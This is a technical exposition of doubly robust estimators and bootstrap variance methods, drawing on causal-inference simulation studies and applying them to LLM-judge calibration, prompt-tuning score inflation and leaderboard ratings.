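Double robustness means that the direct term has mean zero if either model is correct, so the estimate is centred on the target. For the plug-in variance to be correct in general, the estimate must also be insensitive to both models. Its sensitivity to each model vanishes when the other is correct, so the usual guarantee for the variance requires both models to be correct.

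Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Double Robust Variance Estimation with Parametric Working Models*. They estimate a treatment's average effect, and a model of who receives the treatment takes the place of the labelling model. They show that the sandwich variance and the refitting bootstrap are both doubly robust. When the treatment and outcome models are both wrong, an accurate variance does not make the confidence intervals reliable. In one of their simulations, the standard errors were within about 1% of their true value, but only 44% of the 95% intervals covered the true effect.

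Shook-Sa and colleagues also estimated the effect of maternal anaemia on birth weight, using data on 782 women from a trial in Zambia. With a deliberately crude outcome model, the standard version of the estimator had a plug-in standard error of 61 grams and a sandwich standard error of 57 grams. With a crude model of who had anaemia, the plug-in standard error was 56 grams and the sandwich 58. The directions of these differences agree with their theory, but the two methods also differed by two grams when both models included all the covariates. The example shows that the choice between the methods can matter little in practice, but it is a weak test of the theory.

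The plug-in variance remains common. Shook-Sa and colleagues cite a review of studies that used targeted maximum likelihood, a popular doubly robust method. Two-thirds of the papers did not report their variance method, and 72% of the rest used the plug-in formula. Several standard software packages also use it for their confidence intervals.

The sandwich variance works because each nuisance model's equation has a solution even if the model is wrong, and the target's equation is centred correctly if either model is right. The formula includes the estimate's sensitivity to every fitted parameter, even when that sensitivity is zero. An evaluator using the wild bootstrap gets the same protection by applying the multipliers to the full influence values, which include one fitting term for the labelling model and one for the prediction model. The evaluator does not have to know which model is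 wrong, because the unneeded term is close to zero in large samples. Kline and Santos note that, unlike a bootstrap that refits everything, their method requires the analyst to derive the effect of the first-stage fit by hand. Once derived, though, the formula is fast to compute. In one of Lok's applications, to the timing of HIV treatment, the bootstrap took more than eight hours on a computing cluster, while the sandwich formula took a few minutes on a laptop.

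Wu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is the Double-Robust Estimator for Causal Inference Not Doubly Robust*, explain that refitting works too because, like shared weights, it preserves the correlation between the errors of the different stages. If the prediction model is exactly right, its residuals average zero at every X, so the estimate is not sensitive to the parameters of the wrong labelling model. The plug-in variance must therefore fail because it omits the variance from fitting the prediction model. The paper's explanation is less convincing because it treats the prediction model as known and attributes the failure to the labelling model's parameters.

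Cross-fitting, which they suggest can correct the plug-in variance, would not do so in the example with a wrong labelling rate. Each fold would use a map with its own fitting error, and averaging these errors over the folds would give the same missing term as before. The plug-in standard error would therefore still be about 3.2 points instead of 3.8.

An evaluator can also fit the nuisance models so that the sensitivities are zero by construction. *Collaborative Indirect Treatment Comparisons with Multiple Distributed Single-arm Trials* (2025) uses this idea, which Vermeulen and Vansteelandt proposed in 2015. In the labelling problem, the evaluator would choose the prediction model's parameters so that the estimate's derivative with respect to the labelling model's parameters is zero. They would choose the labelling model's parameters so that the estimate's derivative with respect to the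 prediction model's parameters is zero. The simple plug-in variance is then right if at least one model is correct.

All of these repairs are for models with a fixed number of parameters. Shook-Sa and colleagues point out that the sandwich formula generally does not work with machine-learning methods, which may have no equation to stack and no influence value to compute.

### Labelling a random tenth of the answers

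An evaluator who controls the labelling can avoid most of this. Suppose each of the 2,000 answers has an independent 10% chance of going to a human grader, regardless of the judge's output. The labelling model is then correct because the evaluator set that probability, and every label gets a weight of 10.

Take the judge's raw verdicts as predictions. Among about 200 labelled answers, the judge has wrongly passed about 50 and wrongly rejected about 10. The correction is 10 × (10 − 50)/2,000, or −20 points, which brings the 80% pass rate down to 60%. The influence value of an answer is

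$$\hat\varphi_i = V_i - 0.60 + 10\,R_i\,(Y_i - V_i),$$

where V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. It is −9.6 for a labelled wrong pass, 9.4 for a labelled wrong rejection, and either 0.4 or −0.6 for every other answer. The average square is 2.94, so the standard error is √(2.94/2,000), or 3.8 points. The 60 or so labelled disagreements account for 93% of the variance.

| Method | Centred on | Standard error (points) |
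|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 80% | 0.9 |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 3.5 |
| Correction with raw verdicts | 60% | 3.8 |
| Correction with calibrated verdicts | 60% | 3.3 |

The raw verdicts are a bad prediction model, since nearly a third of the passed answers are wrong. This widens the interval without biasing the estimate. The evaluator would get a narrower interval by ignoring this judge and averaging the human labels. Calibrated verdicts, which predict 68.75% after a pass and 25% after a rejection, reduce the standard error to 3.3 points, which is about as useful as having 26 extra labels. Even a useless model that predicts 0% for every answer leaves the estimate centred on 60%, though with a standard error of 5.3 points.

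Chen and colleagues describe a compromise between raw and calibrated verdicts that multiplies the verdict by a constant λ before using it as a prediction. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. They prove that the best λ gives the same large-sample precision as full calibration when verdicts and labels are both yes-or-no. Their version of the formula puts the best λ at about 0.39 in this example. If the judge gives graded scores, a flexible map can be more precise than a single constant.

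The figure of 3.8 points depends on how the evaluator draws the sample, because independent draws make the number of labels vary. If 220 answers get labels and each still has a weight of 10, the correction tends to be −22 points instead of −20. Drawing exactly 200 answers removes this source of error, as does dividing by the share that people actually labelled. The true standard error is then 3.6 points, but the plug-in formula still gives 3.8. This is the conservative case described earlier, and most evaluators could accept such a small difference. Calibrated verdicts avoid the problem because their residuals average zero.

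This result depends heavily on the assumption that the labelled answers were chosen at random. Armstrong describes an approach, due to the economist Charles Manski, that drops such assumptions and reports every value consistent with the data. Suppose people had labelled 200 of the 2,000 answers, chosen for unknown reasons, and marked 120 correct. The other 1,800 could all be wrong or all be right, so we would know only that between 6% and 96% of the answers were correct.

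### Flexible models that learn too slowly

A neural network or a random forest can approximate almost any relationship, but even one that would be right with unlimited data is still wrong with 2,000 answers. The formula for the bias of two wrong models still applies, with the current fits in place of their limits. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) describes the product of the two models' errors in this formula as an advantage when one of the models is easy to estimate. For instance, if a simple labelling model is correct, its error shrinks like 1/√n, so the prediction model can learn slowly as long as it eventually approaches the truth.

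When both models converge slowly, collecting more data can make the estimate more accurate but its confidence interval less reliable. Suppose that with 2,000 answers the labelling probabilities are off by about 10% of their value and the predictions by about 10 points. If these errors are strongly correlated, the bias is about one point. This is small relative to a standard error of 3.3 points, and a 95% interval would still have 94% coverage. Now suppose each error shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, slower than the $n^{-1/4}$ usually required. With 200,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.33 points but the bias falls only to 0.32, so coverage drops to 84%.

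Multipliers cannot reveal this bias. The perturbed scores are centred on the estimate, so if the estimate is one point too high, they average one point too high as well. Their spread depends on how much the influence values vary and can't show whether the centre is right. *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) proves that the method works for an orthogonal estimator, but the multipliers reproduce only the sum of influence values, so the proof relies on conditions that force the remainder to vanish.

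Refitting the models in every replicate is not a dependable check either, because a method that smooths too much will do so again on resampled data, and the replicates may be biased in the same direction as the original estimate. Random labelling protects better against this bias, provided the evaluator cross-fits the flexible map.

### Calibration from another population

Evaluators often label one chatbot's answers and reuse the calibration map for the next chatbot. People label none of the new answers, so the chance of a label among them is zero and the doubly robust correction has nothing to work with. The estimate is just the average of the old map's predictions, and its bias is

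$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\mu_{\text{old}}(X) - \mu_{\text{new}}(X)\big].$$

Suppose the judge also passes 80% of a new chatbot's 2,000 answers, but only 50% of these passes are correct instead of 68.75%, perhaps because the new chatbot's mistakes are more persuasive. Its true accuracy is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%, or 45%. The old map still gives 60%, because the judge's pass rate is the same as before. With the map's fitting error included, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval runs from about 54% to 66%.

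Here the influence function does contain a term for the calibration data, and the wild bootstrap reproduces the sampling error correctly. Its interval is valid for the old map's average prediction on the new chatbot's answers. But the residuals can't show whether the map is biased for the new chatbot, because they all come from the old one, where they average zero by construction.

A transferred map is valid if answers given the same verdict are as likely to be correct in the new population as in the old one. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. If both conditions fail for the new chatbot, neither method is valid, and Fiedler's measurements on biology questions suggest that such failures happen. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between the calibration and test populations to future work.

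The evaluator can still make the assumption explicit. In the approach that Armstrong reviews, the analyst enlarges the model until it plausibly includes the truth, often by limiting how wrong the original could be, and then requires the interval to cover the target throughout the larger model. If the evaluator assumes that the old map's average error on the new answers is at most five points, a simple version widens the interval by five points on each side, to between 49% and 71%. This interval still misses the true 45%, because the actual error is 15 points. The old labels cannot provide the limit, but labeling a random sample of 100 new answers would estimate the map's average error with a standard error of about five points. That is precise enough to detect a 15-point error in most samples, but not a five-point error.

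## Simulation studies from causal inference

A simulation can show whether 1,000 observations are enough, which large-sample theory does not. The analyst invents the population and therefore knows the true target. Two studies have tested the wild bootstrap this way, using deliberately wrong models. Both come from causal inference, the study of how to estimate treatment effects, often from data without random assignment.

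### Whose effect is it?

A treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the treatment and their outcome without it. One of the two outcomes is missing for each person, much as the human grade is missing for most of a chatbot's answers. Comparing treated with untreated people can mislead if, for example, doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients.

The doubly robust estimator handles this the same way as before. The *propensity score* π(X), which is the chance that a person with characteristics X gets the treatment, replaces the labelling model. Two outcome models replace the prediction model, with $\mu_1(X)$ predicting the outcome with treatment and $\mu_0(X)$ the outcome without it.

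Treatment effects usually differ between people, so an average effect depends on which people it covers. Suppose a drug shortens an illness by six days in severe cases and by two days in mild ones. Half of all patients have the severe form, and doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones.

| Average effect on | Weight of each patient | Severe | Mild | Effect (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
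| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| The treated | π | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The untreated (controls) | 1 − π | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| The overlap population | π(1 − π) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

The overlap population gives the most weight to patients whose chance of treatment was close to 50%, because the data contain good comparisons for them. In the last three rows, the weights depend on the propensity score, so the score helps define the target as well as estimate it.

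### 1,000 samples of 1,000 people

Matsouaka and colleagues simulated people with four basic characteristics, which influenced both treatment and outcome directly and through their squares and products. About 46% of people got the treatment. The true effect was 18.3 on the treated and 16.3 on the controls. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people and computed 1,000 bootstrap replicates for each sample. Their wrong models left out the squares and products. This error is severe in the outcome models because a squared term produces most of the variation in outcomes.

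The table compares each method's median standard error with the actual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimates over the 1,000 samples. Coverage of 95% intervals is in brackets. The wild bootstrap uses random signs.

| Correct models | Effect on | Actual | Wild bootstrap | Ordinary bootstrap | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Treated | 0.93 | 0.92 (95%) | 0.92 (95%) | 1.26 (99%) |
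| Both | Controls | 0.81 | 0.85 (95%) | 0.78 (94%) | 1.05 (98%) |
| Propensity only | Treated | 1.04 | 1.32 (99%) | 1.01 (95%) | 1.33 (99%) |
| Propensity only | Controls | 3.80 | 3.19 (93%) | 1.98 (80%) | 2.81 (93%) |

The wild bootstrap worked as intended when both models were correct. It did about as well when only the outcome models were correct, with coverage of 95% for the treated and 96% for the controls. With 1,000 samples, simulation noise alone can move estimated coverage about 1.4 points either way from a true value of 95%.

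The sandwich standard errors were 30% to 35% too large even when the models were correct. In that case, the sandwich and plug-in variances should in theory agree in large samples. They did agree in the later study, so the cause is more likely a detail of the 2022 implementation than the method itself.

When only the propensity model was correct, the result for the treated agreed with the theory in the previous section. The influence function that Matsouaka and colleagues perturb omits the terms for the fitted coefficients of the two models, which made the standard error 27% too large. The ordinary bootstrap refits both models, and its standard error was nearly exact.

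For the controls, every method understated the error. The analyst has to estimate how the controls would have fared with treatment from the few treated people who resemble them. Those people carry large weights, and the squared term that the wrong model omits is four times as large in treated outcomes as in untreated ones. A few unusual samples can produce very large errors, while most samples make the estimate look more precise than it is.

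Matsouaka and colleagues conclude from such results that the wild bootstrap is more robust to wrong models than the ordinary bootstrap. The comparison with the treated suggests that its advantage was partly luck. Leaving out the fitting terms tends to widen the interval when the propensity model is correct. For the controls, this probably offset some of a shortfall that appeared in full with the ordinary bootstrap.

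When both models were wrong, the wild bootstrap estimated the standard error for the controls exactly, at 2.76, but its intervals covered the true effect in only 82% of samples. The effect estimates had a bias of 13%, or about 0.8 standard errors. If the errors were normal and the standard error constant, a bias of that size would reduce coverage to about 88%, so it explains most of the loss.

### When the target depends on the propensity score

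Li and colleagues used nearly the same simulated population but drew 2,000 samples and used 200 replicates for each. They estimated the effect on five populations: everyone, the treated, the overlap population, and two similar populations defined by "matching" and "entropy" weights. They also tried two versions of the influence function.

The first version treats the propensity score as known. The second adds a term for its estimation,

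$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[g]}\,g'(\pi)\,\big(\tau(X)-\theta\big)\,(T-\pi).$$

Here g is the weight that defines the population, as in the table of patients, and g′ is its slope as π changes. T is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, τ(X) is the average effect on people with characteristics X, and θ is the target. When the target is the average effect on everyone, g is always 1, so g′ and the term are both zero. The term is also zero if the treatment affects everyone equally, because the average effect is then the same for every population. In the simulations with a constant effect, all the methods gave similar standard errors.

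When effects varied, the term mattered a great deal. These are the results with 20% of people treated, both models correct and random-sign multipliers.

| Method | Everyone | Treated | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual standard error | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Wild bootstrap without the term | 0.60 (94%) | 0.98 (80%) | 0.70 (88%) |
| Wild bootstrap with the term | 0.60 (94%) | 1.49 (94%) | 1.00 (97%) |
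| Sandwich | 0.60 (94%) | 1.49 (94%) | 0.87 (95%) |

The mix of treated people varies from sample to sample, and the effect on the treated varies with it. The version without the term ignores this variation. Li and colleagues also tried a bootstrap that resamples people and refits the outcome models but keeps each person's original propensity score. Its intervals also covered the effect on the treated in 80% of samples, compared with 94% for an ordinary bootstrap that refits everything. So the low coverage comes from leaving out a source of error and has little to do with using multipliers instead of resampling.

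Including the term makes the interval for the overlap population somewhat too wide. The term allows for a propensity score estimated without assuming any particular form, but the simulation fitted a logistic model with eight coefficients, whose estimation error is more limited. The actual variance therefore lies between the estimates with and without the term. For the treated, the term is almost exactly right because the simulated effect is nearly a linear combination of the variables in the propensity model.

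This differs from the earlier example, where estimating known labelling rates made a score *more* precise, because the rates there only weighted the labels and did not affect the target. For the overlap population, an error in the estimated rates also changes whom the average covers.

The choice can affect whether a result counts as significant. Li and colleagues analysed survey data on fish consumption and blood mercury in 591 people over 40, after altering the outcome to make the effect vary with age and gender. For the matching-weight population, the random-sign wild bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.03 without the term and 0.17 with it. The ordinary bootstrap gave 0.07.

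For the effect on everyone, Li and colleagues recommend the wild bootstrap or the bootstrap that keeps the propensity scores fixed. The recommendation is sound when the outcome models are correct. But with 20% treated and only the propensity model correct, coverage was 89% for the wild bootstrap, 78% for the ordinary bootstrap and 72% for the sandwich estimator. Their median standard errors were 3.2, 2.2 and 1.8, respectively, all below the actual standard error of 4.0.

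A wild bootstrap of the full influence values, the repair recommended in theory, would give the same standard error as the sandwich, so it too would cover the target only about 72% of the time. Adding the missing terms is right in large samples, but it would have made the interval worse here, with 1,000 people of whom about 200 were treated.

### The 2022 formula already contains the term

Matsouaka and colleagues found in 2022 that the wild bootstrap worked well for the treatment effect on the treated, while Li and colleagues found that one version of it failed badly for the same effect. The two findings are compatible, because a few lines of algebra show that Matsouaka and colleagues used the version that works.

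The second version of the influence function is

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[g]}\Big\{g\,\big[F+\tau(X)-\theta\big] + g'(\pi)\big(\tau(X)-\theta\big)(T-\pi)\Big\},$$

$$F = \frac{T}{\pi}\big(Y-\mu_1(X)\big) - \frac{1-T}{1-\pi}\big(Y-\mu_0(X)\big).$$

For the treated, g = π, its slope is 1, and E[g] is the share of people treated, p. The two parts that contain τ(X) − θ then combine:

$$\pi\,\big(\tau(X)-\theta\big) + (T-\pi)\big(\tau(X)-\theta\big) = T\,\big(\tau(X)-\theta\big).$$

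Since τ(X) = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X), the prediction μ₁(X) cancels and leaves

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{p}\Big[T\,\big(Y-\mu_0(X)-\theta\big) - (1-T)\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\big(Y-\mu_0(X)\big)\Big].$$

The formula in the 2022 study is

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{p}\Big[\frac{T-\pi}{1-\pi}\big(Y-\mu_0(X)\big) - T\theta\Big].$$

For a treated person the fraction is 1, and for an untreated person it is −π/(1 − π), so the two expressions are identical. The same steps with g = 1 − π give the 2022 formula for the controls. The derivation does not assume that the models are correct, so the formulas also agree when the analyst substitutes fitted values.

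Matsouaka and colleagues average over the people who were treated, whereas Li and colleagues average the predicted effects over everyone, weighted by the estimated propensity score. The two estimates are the same if the logistic propensity model includes all the variables in the outcome models. If it leaves some out, the weighted population no longer matches the treated one. With 20% treated and only the outcome models correct, the bias for the treated was 3.9% in Li and colleagues' 2025 study and 0.04% in Matsouaka and colleagues' 2022 study. Li and colleagues call their estimator for the treated doubly robust, but correct outcome models did not fully remove its bias.

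### Good coverage for the wrong reasons

Coverage alone can make a poor method look sound. In one of the 2022 settings, the treatment raised everyone's outcome by exactly 4 and both models were wrong. The estimates for the treated were off by 2.1 on average, more than half of the true effect, yet the wild bootstrap intervals covered the truth 94% of the time. The bias was about as large as the median standard error, which was also 2.1. With a constant standard error and normally distributed errors, coverage would have been about 85%. The extra coverage probably came from samples in which the largest errors coincided with the widest intervals. The ordinary bootstrap had a smaller standard error, 1.7, and its intervals covered the truth only 82% of the time.

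Two variance errors can also cancel. In the 2025 study, leaving out the propensity term gave 80% coverage for the treated when both models were correct. With wrong outcome models, coverage rose to 95% because the estimated standard error increased from 0.98 to 1.61, close to the actual 1.58.

Coverage can also look correct when the estimate is biased and its standard error is overstated. For the overlap population with only the outcome models correct, the estimate was biased by 3.8%. The sandwich estimated the standard error almost perfectly, but its intervals covered the target 88% of the time. The wild bootstrap with the added term overstated the standard error by 22%, and its intervals covered the target 95% of the time.

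For this reason Li and colleagues advise checking the bias first, then comparing the estimated variance with the actual variance, and then checking coverage. If the estimate is biased, an accurate variance estimate describes its spread around what they call a "shifted estimand", the pseudo-parameter of the previous section. An analyst can follow this advice only in a simulation, because with real data they know neither the bias nor the actual variance.

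### Small samples and large weights

The ordinary bootstrap performed best in the smallest samples. In samples of 100 people, about 20 of them treated, Matsouaka and colleagues found that it had the best coverage overall, and that most intervals for the effect on the controls covered the truth less than 90% of the time. In samples of 50 people, about 40 of them treated, Li and colleagues found that only the ordinary bootstrap performed acceptably. The sandwich estimator failed to produce a number in 322 to 626 of the 2,000 samples, depending on the effect and the models.

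Overfitting is a likely reason. If an analyst fits a linear model with eight coefficients to ten untreated people, the average squared residual is only about a fifth of the true noise variance. The influence values contain these residuals, so the wild bootstrap understates the uncertainty too. The ordinary bootstrap refits the models, and its intervals are wider because the fitted models change sharply from one resample to the next.

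Unequal weights can also reduce the information in a large sample. The *effective sample size* is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of people when all the weights are equal and falls when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In a 2022 simulation setting where treated and untreated people had little in common, about 510 untreated people had an effective sample size of only 53 for estimating the effect on the treated. All the methods had larger biases and standard errors in that setting.

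Matsouaka and colleagues also analyzed real data on 5,735 critically ill patients. The 3,551 untreated patients had an effective sample size of 567. They estimated the effect of a heart catheter on the logarithm of the treated patients' length of stay. Random-sign multipliers gave a standard error of 0.053 and a p-value of 0.06, while exponential multipliers gave 0.046 and 0.03. The difference probably comes from the interquartile rule again, and it moved the p-value across the usual 5% threshold.

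### Refitting flexible models

Refitting everything is not always a safe fallback. In *Improved inference for doubly robust estimators of heterogeneous treatment effects*, Shin and Antonelli (2021) bootstrapped estimators of how an effect varies with people's characteristics. The estimators were based on double machine learning, the combination of orthogonal estimators and cross-fitting described earlier. Bootstrapping improved the intervals when the nuisance models were linear and had few variables. With random forests, splines or the lasso (a regression that shrinks many coefficients to zero), the bootstrap standard errors were either still too small or far too large, in some cases more than twice the actual value.

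The usual large-sample formula did not solve the problem either. With random forests, it understated the standard error at every sample size Shin and Antonelli tried. They did not test the wild bootstrap, but it would give the same standard error as the formula because it perturbs the same influence values. They also warn that resampling the data while holding the fitted models fixed will probably give intervals that are too narrow.

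Their alternative uses Bayesian nuisance models, which produce many plausible versions of each fitted function. They add the variance from resampling the data without refitting the models to the variance from recomputing the estimate with each plausible version of the fitted functions. They prove that this sum is accurate in large samples if both models are correct and converge fast enough. Otherwise, they expect it to be too large, but generally well below twice the true variance, so the intervals would be at most about 40% too wide. In their simulations, coverage was about 95% or higher in every setting, including those where flexible regression trees converged too slowly for the theory to apply.

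### From patients to chatbot answers

When an evaluator is more likely to label some answers than others, the closest parallel is the average treatment effect on everyone. The share of correct answers is an average over all answers, so the labelling rates do not define the target and the influence function needs no term for the population.

That changes if the evaluator estimates the population too. Suppose a developer has human grades on benchmark prompts but wants the accuracy on prompts that real users send. The developer could train a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart and use its output to weight the benchmark answers. The user prompts then correspond to the treated people. An interval that treats the classifier's output as known would leave out the variation from sampling user prompts. The same kind of omission cut coverage for the treated to 80%.

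The small-sample results are also relevant, because an evaluation with 1,000 answers may have only 100 or 200 human labels, and far fewer of one kind. A calibration map with many coefficients can then produce residuals that are too small, as the outcome models did with ten untreated people. Cross-fitting reduces this problem, but neither wild bootstrap study used it.

The coverage figures do not carry over to AI evaluations. The simulated outcomes had no upper limit and depended on a large squared term, which made some errors enormous. A right-or-wrong grade lies between 0 and 1, so only the weights can become extreme. Random labelling also rules out a wrong propensity model. But the simulated people were independent, whereas benchmark questions often come in groups.

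Both wild bootstrap studies also assume that the recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated people. Neither study tested a failure of this assumption, because even their wrong models included all four basic characteristics and left out only squares and products. In an AI evaluation, the corresponding assumption fails if a judge is more lenient toward a chatbot whose answers nobody has labelled.

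## Experiments with the method on AI benchmarks and leaderboards

Two papers from 2026 apply the wild bootstrap to evaluations of language models. One scores a system after a search for better prompts, and the other ranks 30 models on ten kinds of task based on users' votes. A third paper also derives influence values for leaderboards but computes its intervals from a closed-form covariance.

### Scoring a system after prompt tuning

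Developers often try many prompts on benchmark questions and report the score of the best one. That score is too high on average, because luck helps decide which prompt scores best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In one of their simulations, every prompt has the same true accuracy of about 60%, and each team tests its prompts on 500 questions. The best of three prompts scores 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 50 scores 4.0 points too high. A team that tries 50 prompts beats a team that tries three in 94% of the simulated contests.

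Their method, SIREN, starts once the tuning is over:

1. Freeze the shortlist, meaning the K prompts that the search kept.
2. Take M benchmark items that the search did not use, and split them at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Compute each prompt's accuracy $\hat S_k$ on the scoring half, and turn the accuracies into weights with the softmax function, $\hat q_k = e^{\hat S_k/\tau}/\sum_l e^{\hat S_l/\tau}$.
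4. Compute each prompt's accuracy $\hat T_k$ on the held-out half, and take the weighted average of these accuracies.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weighted average is the expected score of a developer who picks one prompt at random with probabilities $\hat q_k$. Nearly all the weight goes to the best prompt when the temperature τ is low, and the weights become almost equal as τ rises.

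The interval around this score describes how much the score would vary with a fresh set of M items. It treats the shortlist as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from rerunning the search and getting different prompts.

### The two effects of an item

A benchmark item can affect the score in two ways. In the held-out half it changes the accuracies that enter the average, and in the scoring half it changes the weights. For a single split with softmax weights, the influence value of item i works out as

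$$\hat\psi_i = \sum_k \hat q_k\,\hat\Gamma^T_{ik} + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \hat q_k\,(\hat T_k - \hat Y)\,\hat\Gamma^S_{ik},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the split's weighted average. $\hat\Gamma^T_{ik}$ is prompt k's result on the item minus its average on the held-out half, multiplied by 2 because only half of the items are there. It is zero if the item is in the scoring half. $\hat\Gamma^S_{ik}$ is the same quantity for the scoring half. The first sum is the direct term from earlier, and the second is the fitting term, with the selection weights as the fitted component.

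If two prompts answer 30% and 20% of the items correctly in both halves and τ is 0.1, their weights are 73% and 27%. An item that only the better prompt gets right has an influence value of 0.92 if it is in the held-out half and 0.35 if it is in the scoring half. If the two prompts succeed independently, the selection term accounts for about 10% of the variance, and an interval that omits this term would be about 5% too narrow.

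SIREN averages these values over the splits, centres them and applies Gaussian multipliers. Each item gets one multiplier, which is used for all the systems and tuning budgets in the comparison. For simultaneous intervals, SIREN takes the largest absolute deviation without dividing by the standard errors, so all the intervals have the same width, the drawback Callaway and Sant'Anna noted.

Zhang and colleagues tested the coverage of SIREN's 95% intervals with two, five and ten prompts and 100 to 2,000 items, simulating 2,000 datasets per setting. Coverage was between 93.9% and 95.9%, and always within 0.6 points of 95% with at least 500 items. When the models' answers also varied randomly, coverage was 95.05%. The coverage sweep used the average of SIREN's own estimate over many simulated datasets as the true value. It therefore checks the width of the interval but cannot detect a difference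 between SIREN's score and the one a developer wants.

The approximation gives nearly the same interval widths as resampling the items and recomputing all the splits and weights. The average widths differed by at most 0.8% in three settings. For 500 items, ten prompts, five splits and 1,000 draws, the multipliers took 7.5 milliseconds and the resampling took 281, about 38 times as long. Neither method has to run a language model again, so both times are negligible next to the time it takes to collect the answers.

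### Why a hard choice between prompts breaks the interval

The softmax replaces the usual rule of taking the prompt with the highest score, because under that rule the influence function misses the effect of the choice. A tiny change in the scores almost never changes which prompt is best, so the derivative of the selection rule is zero and the second term of the influence value disappears. In real samples, though, a few items can change which of two similar prompts is chosen.

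Zhang and colleagues simulated two prompts on 500 items and varied the difference in quality between the prompts. The accuracy gaps in the table follow from their simulation's formula.

| True accuracy gap (points) | Coverage, best prompt only | Coverage, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| 1.8 | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| 3.7 | 89.8% | 95.2% |
| 5.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% |

Across all 17 gaps tested between the prompts, coverage with softmax stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. With a hard choice of the winning prompt, the bootstrap standard error was up to 15% too small. This problem occurs at intermediate gaps, where the winner changes from sample to sample and the change affects the score. When the prompts are equally good, it makes little difference which one wins, and when they are far apart, the same one wins every time.

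They also tried a compromise that switches from a hard choice to softmax when more than 10% of the splits disagree with the majority about the winner. This raised coverage at a gap of 3.7 points to 93.5%. The switch is itself a hard choice, so the compromise has the same weakness on a smaller scale near the 10% threshold.

### What the MMLU-Pro comparison measures

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on math and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They tuned with random search and with DSPy, a framework that writes and tests prompts automatically, and ran each tuner at four budgets. The table shows how far each method's score was from a common reference, in percentage points, averaged over the 44 combinations of model and budget.

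| Subject and tuner | Best prompt, same questions | Best prompt, held-out questions | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Most of the difference in these figures comes from the choice of reference, so they are weaker evidence for SIREN than they appear. The reference applies SIREN's own softmax rule to 100,000 random splits of the same scores. SIREN uses ten such splits, so its small errors mainly show that ten splits approximate 100,000 well.

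The rule also doesn't match how most developers would choose prompts. The main experiment sets τ to 1, while the accuracies lie between 0 and 1. Two prompts that score 30% and 20% then get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, which gives a SIREN score of 25.2%. At this temperature the score is close to a plain average over the shortlist, including its bad prompts. The selection term accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in the two-prompt example, so the experiment hardly tests this term, which is the new part of the influence function.

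For Qwen2.5-7B, the best prompt found by random search with the smallest budget scored 32.4% on the math questions, while SIREN's score was 21.3%. Picking the best prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half gave 32.3%, so reusing the questions inflated the score very little. Nearly all of the 11-point gap exists because SIREN gives weight to prompts that the developer would discard. The default prompt scored 32.5%, so tuning made almost no difference for a developer who deploys the best prompt, but someone relying on SIREN's score would think that tuning had lowered performance by about 11 points.

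The averages support the same conclusion. For math with random search, 2.25 of the 3.06 points remain when choosing and scoring use separate questions, so optimism from reusing the questions can account for only about 0.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues say that the comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules, and they ran another analysis in which each method has its own target. Over 176 combinations, the mean absolute error was 0.22 points for the best-prompt score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were also correct in 165 cases about whether tuning had beaten the default. Sampling about 1,250 questions would by itself move a score by roughly one point, so these errors probably reflect bias more than the total error of a single report. Even so, SIREN's errors are no smaller. In a separate check on law questions, SIREN's score was 0.66 points higher than the score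 of the same softmax rule on outside test questions.

The simulation with equally good prompts is better evidence that SIREN avoids the winner's curse. The best prompt and the average prompt have the same accuracy in that simulation, so the choice of rule does not affect the target. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points with shortlists of up to 50 prompts, compared with 4.0 for the best-prompt score.

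The experiment also includes PromptEval, which saves money by testing only some combinations of prompt and question. It fits a Rasch model, an item response model in which all questions discriminate equally well, and uses it to predict the missing results. For DSPy on math, its scores were about 8 points below the reference with 5% of the combinations observed and 1.5 to 1.9 points above it with 20%. With all of them observed, it returns the best prompt's score. The 8-point error is a bias of the fitted model. It is far too large to be another difference in rules, since SIREN's rule already gives lower scores than the best prompt.

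### Sharing votes between tasks

A leaderboard has a related problem when it reports separate rankings for coding, math and writing. Each task gets only a fraction of the votes, so ratings fitted to one task at a time are noisy. A single overall rating has less noise but hides the differences between tasks. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, propose a compromise. (They are not the Li and colleagues who simulated treatment effects.)

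They give each model m a score on each task t and assume that a few underlying skills explain all the scores:

$$\Theta_{t,m} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_{tk}\,\ell_{mk}, \qquad P(m \text{ beats } m' \text{ on task } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Theta_{t,m}-\Theta_{t,m'})}}.$$

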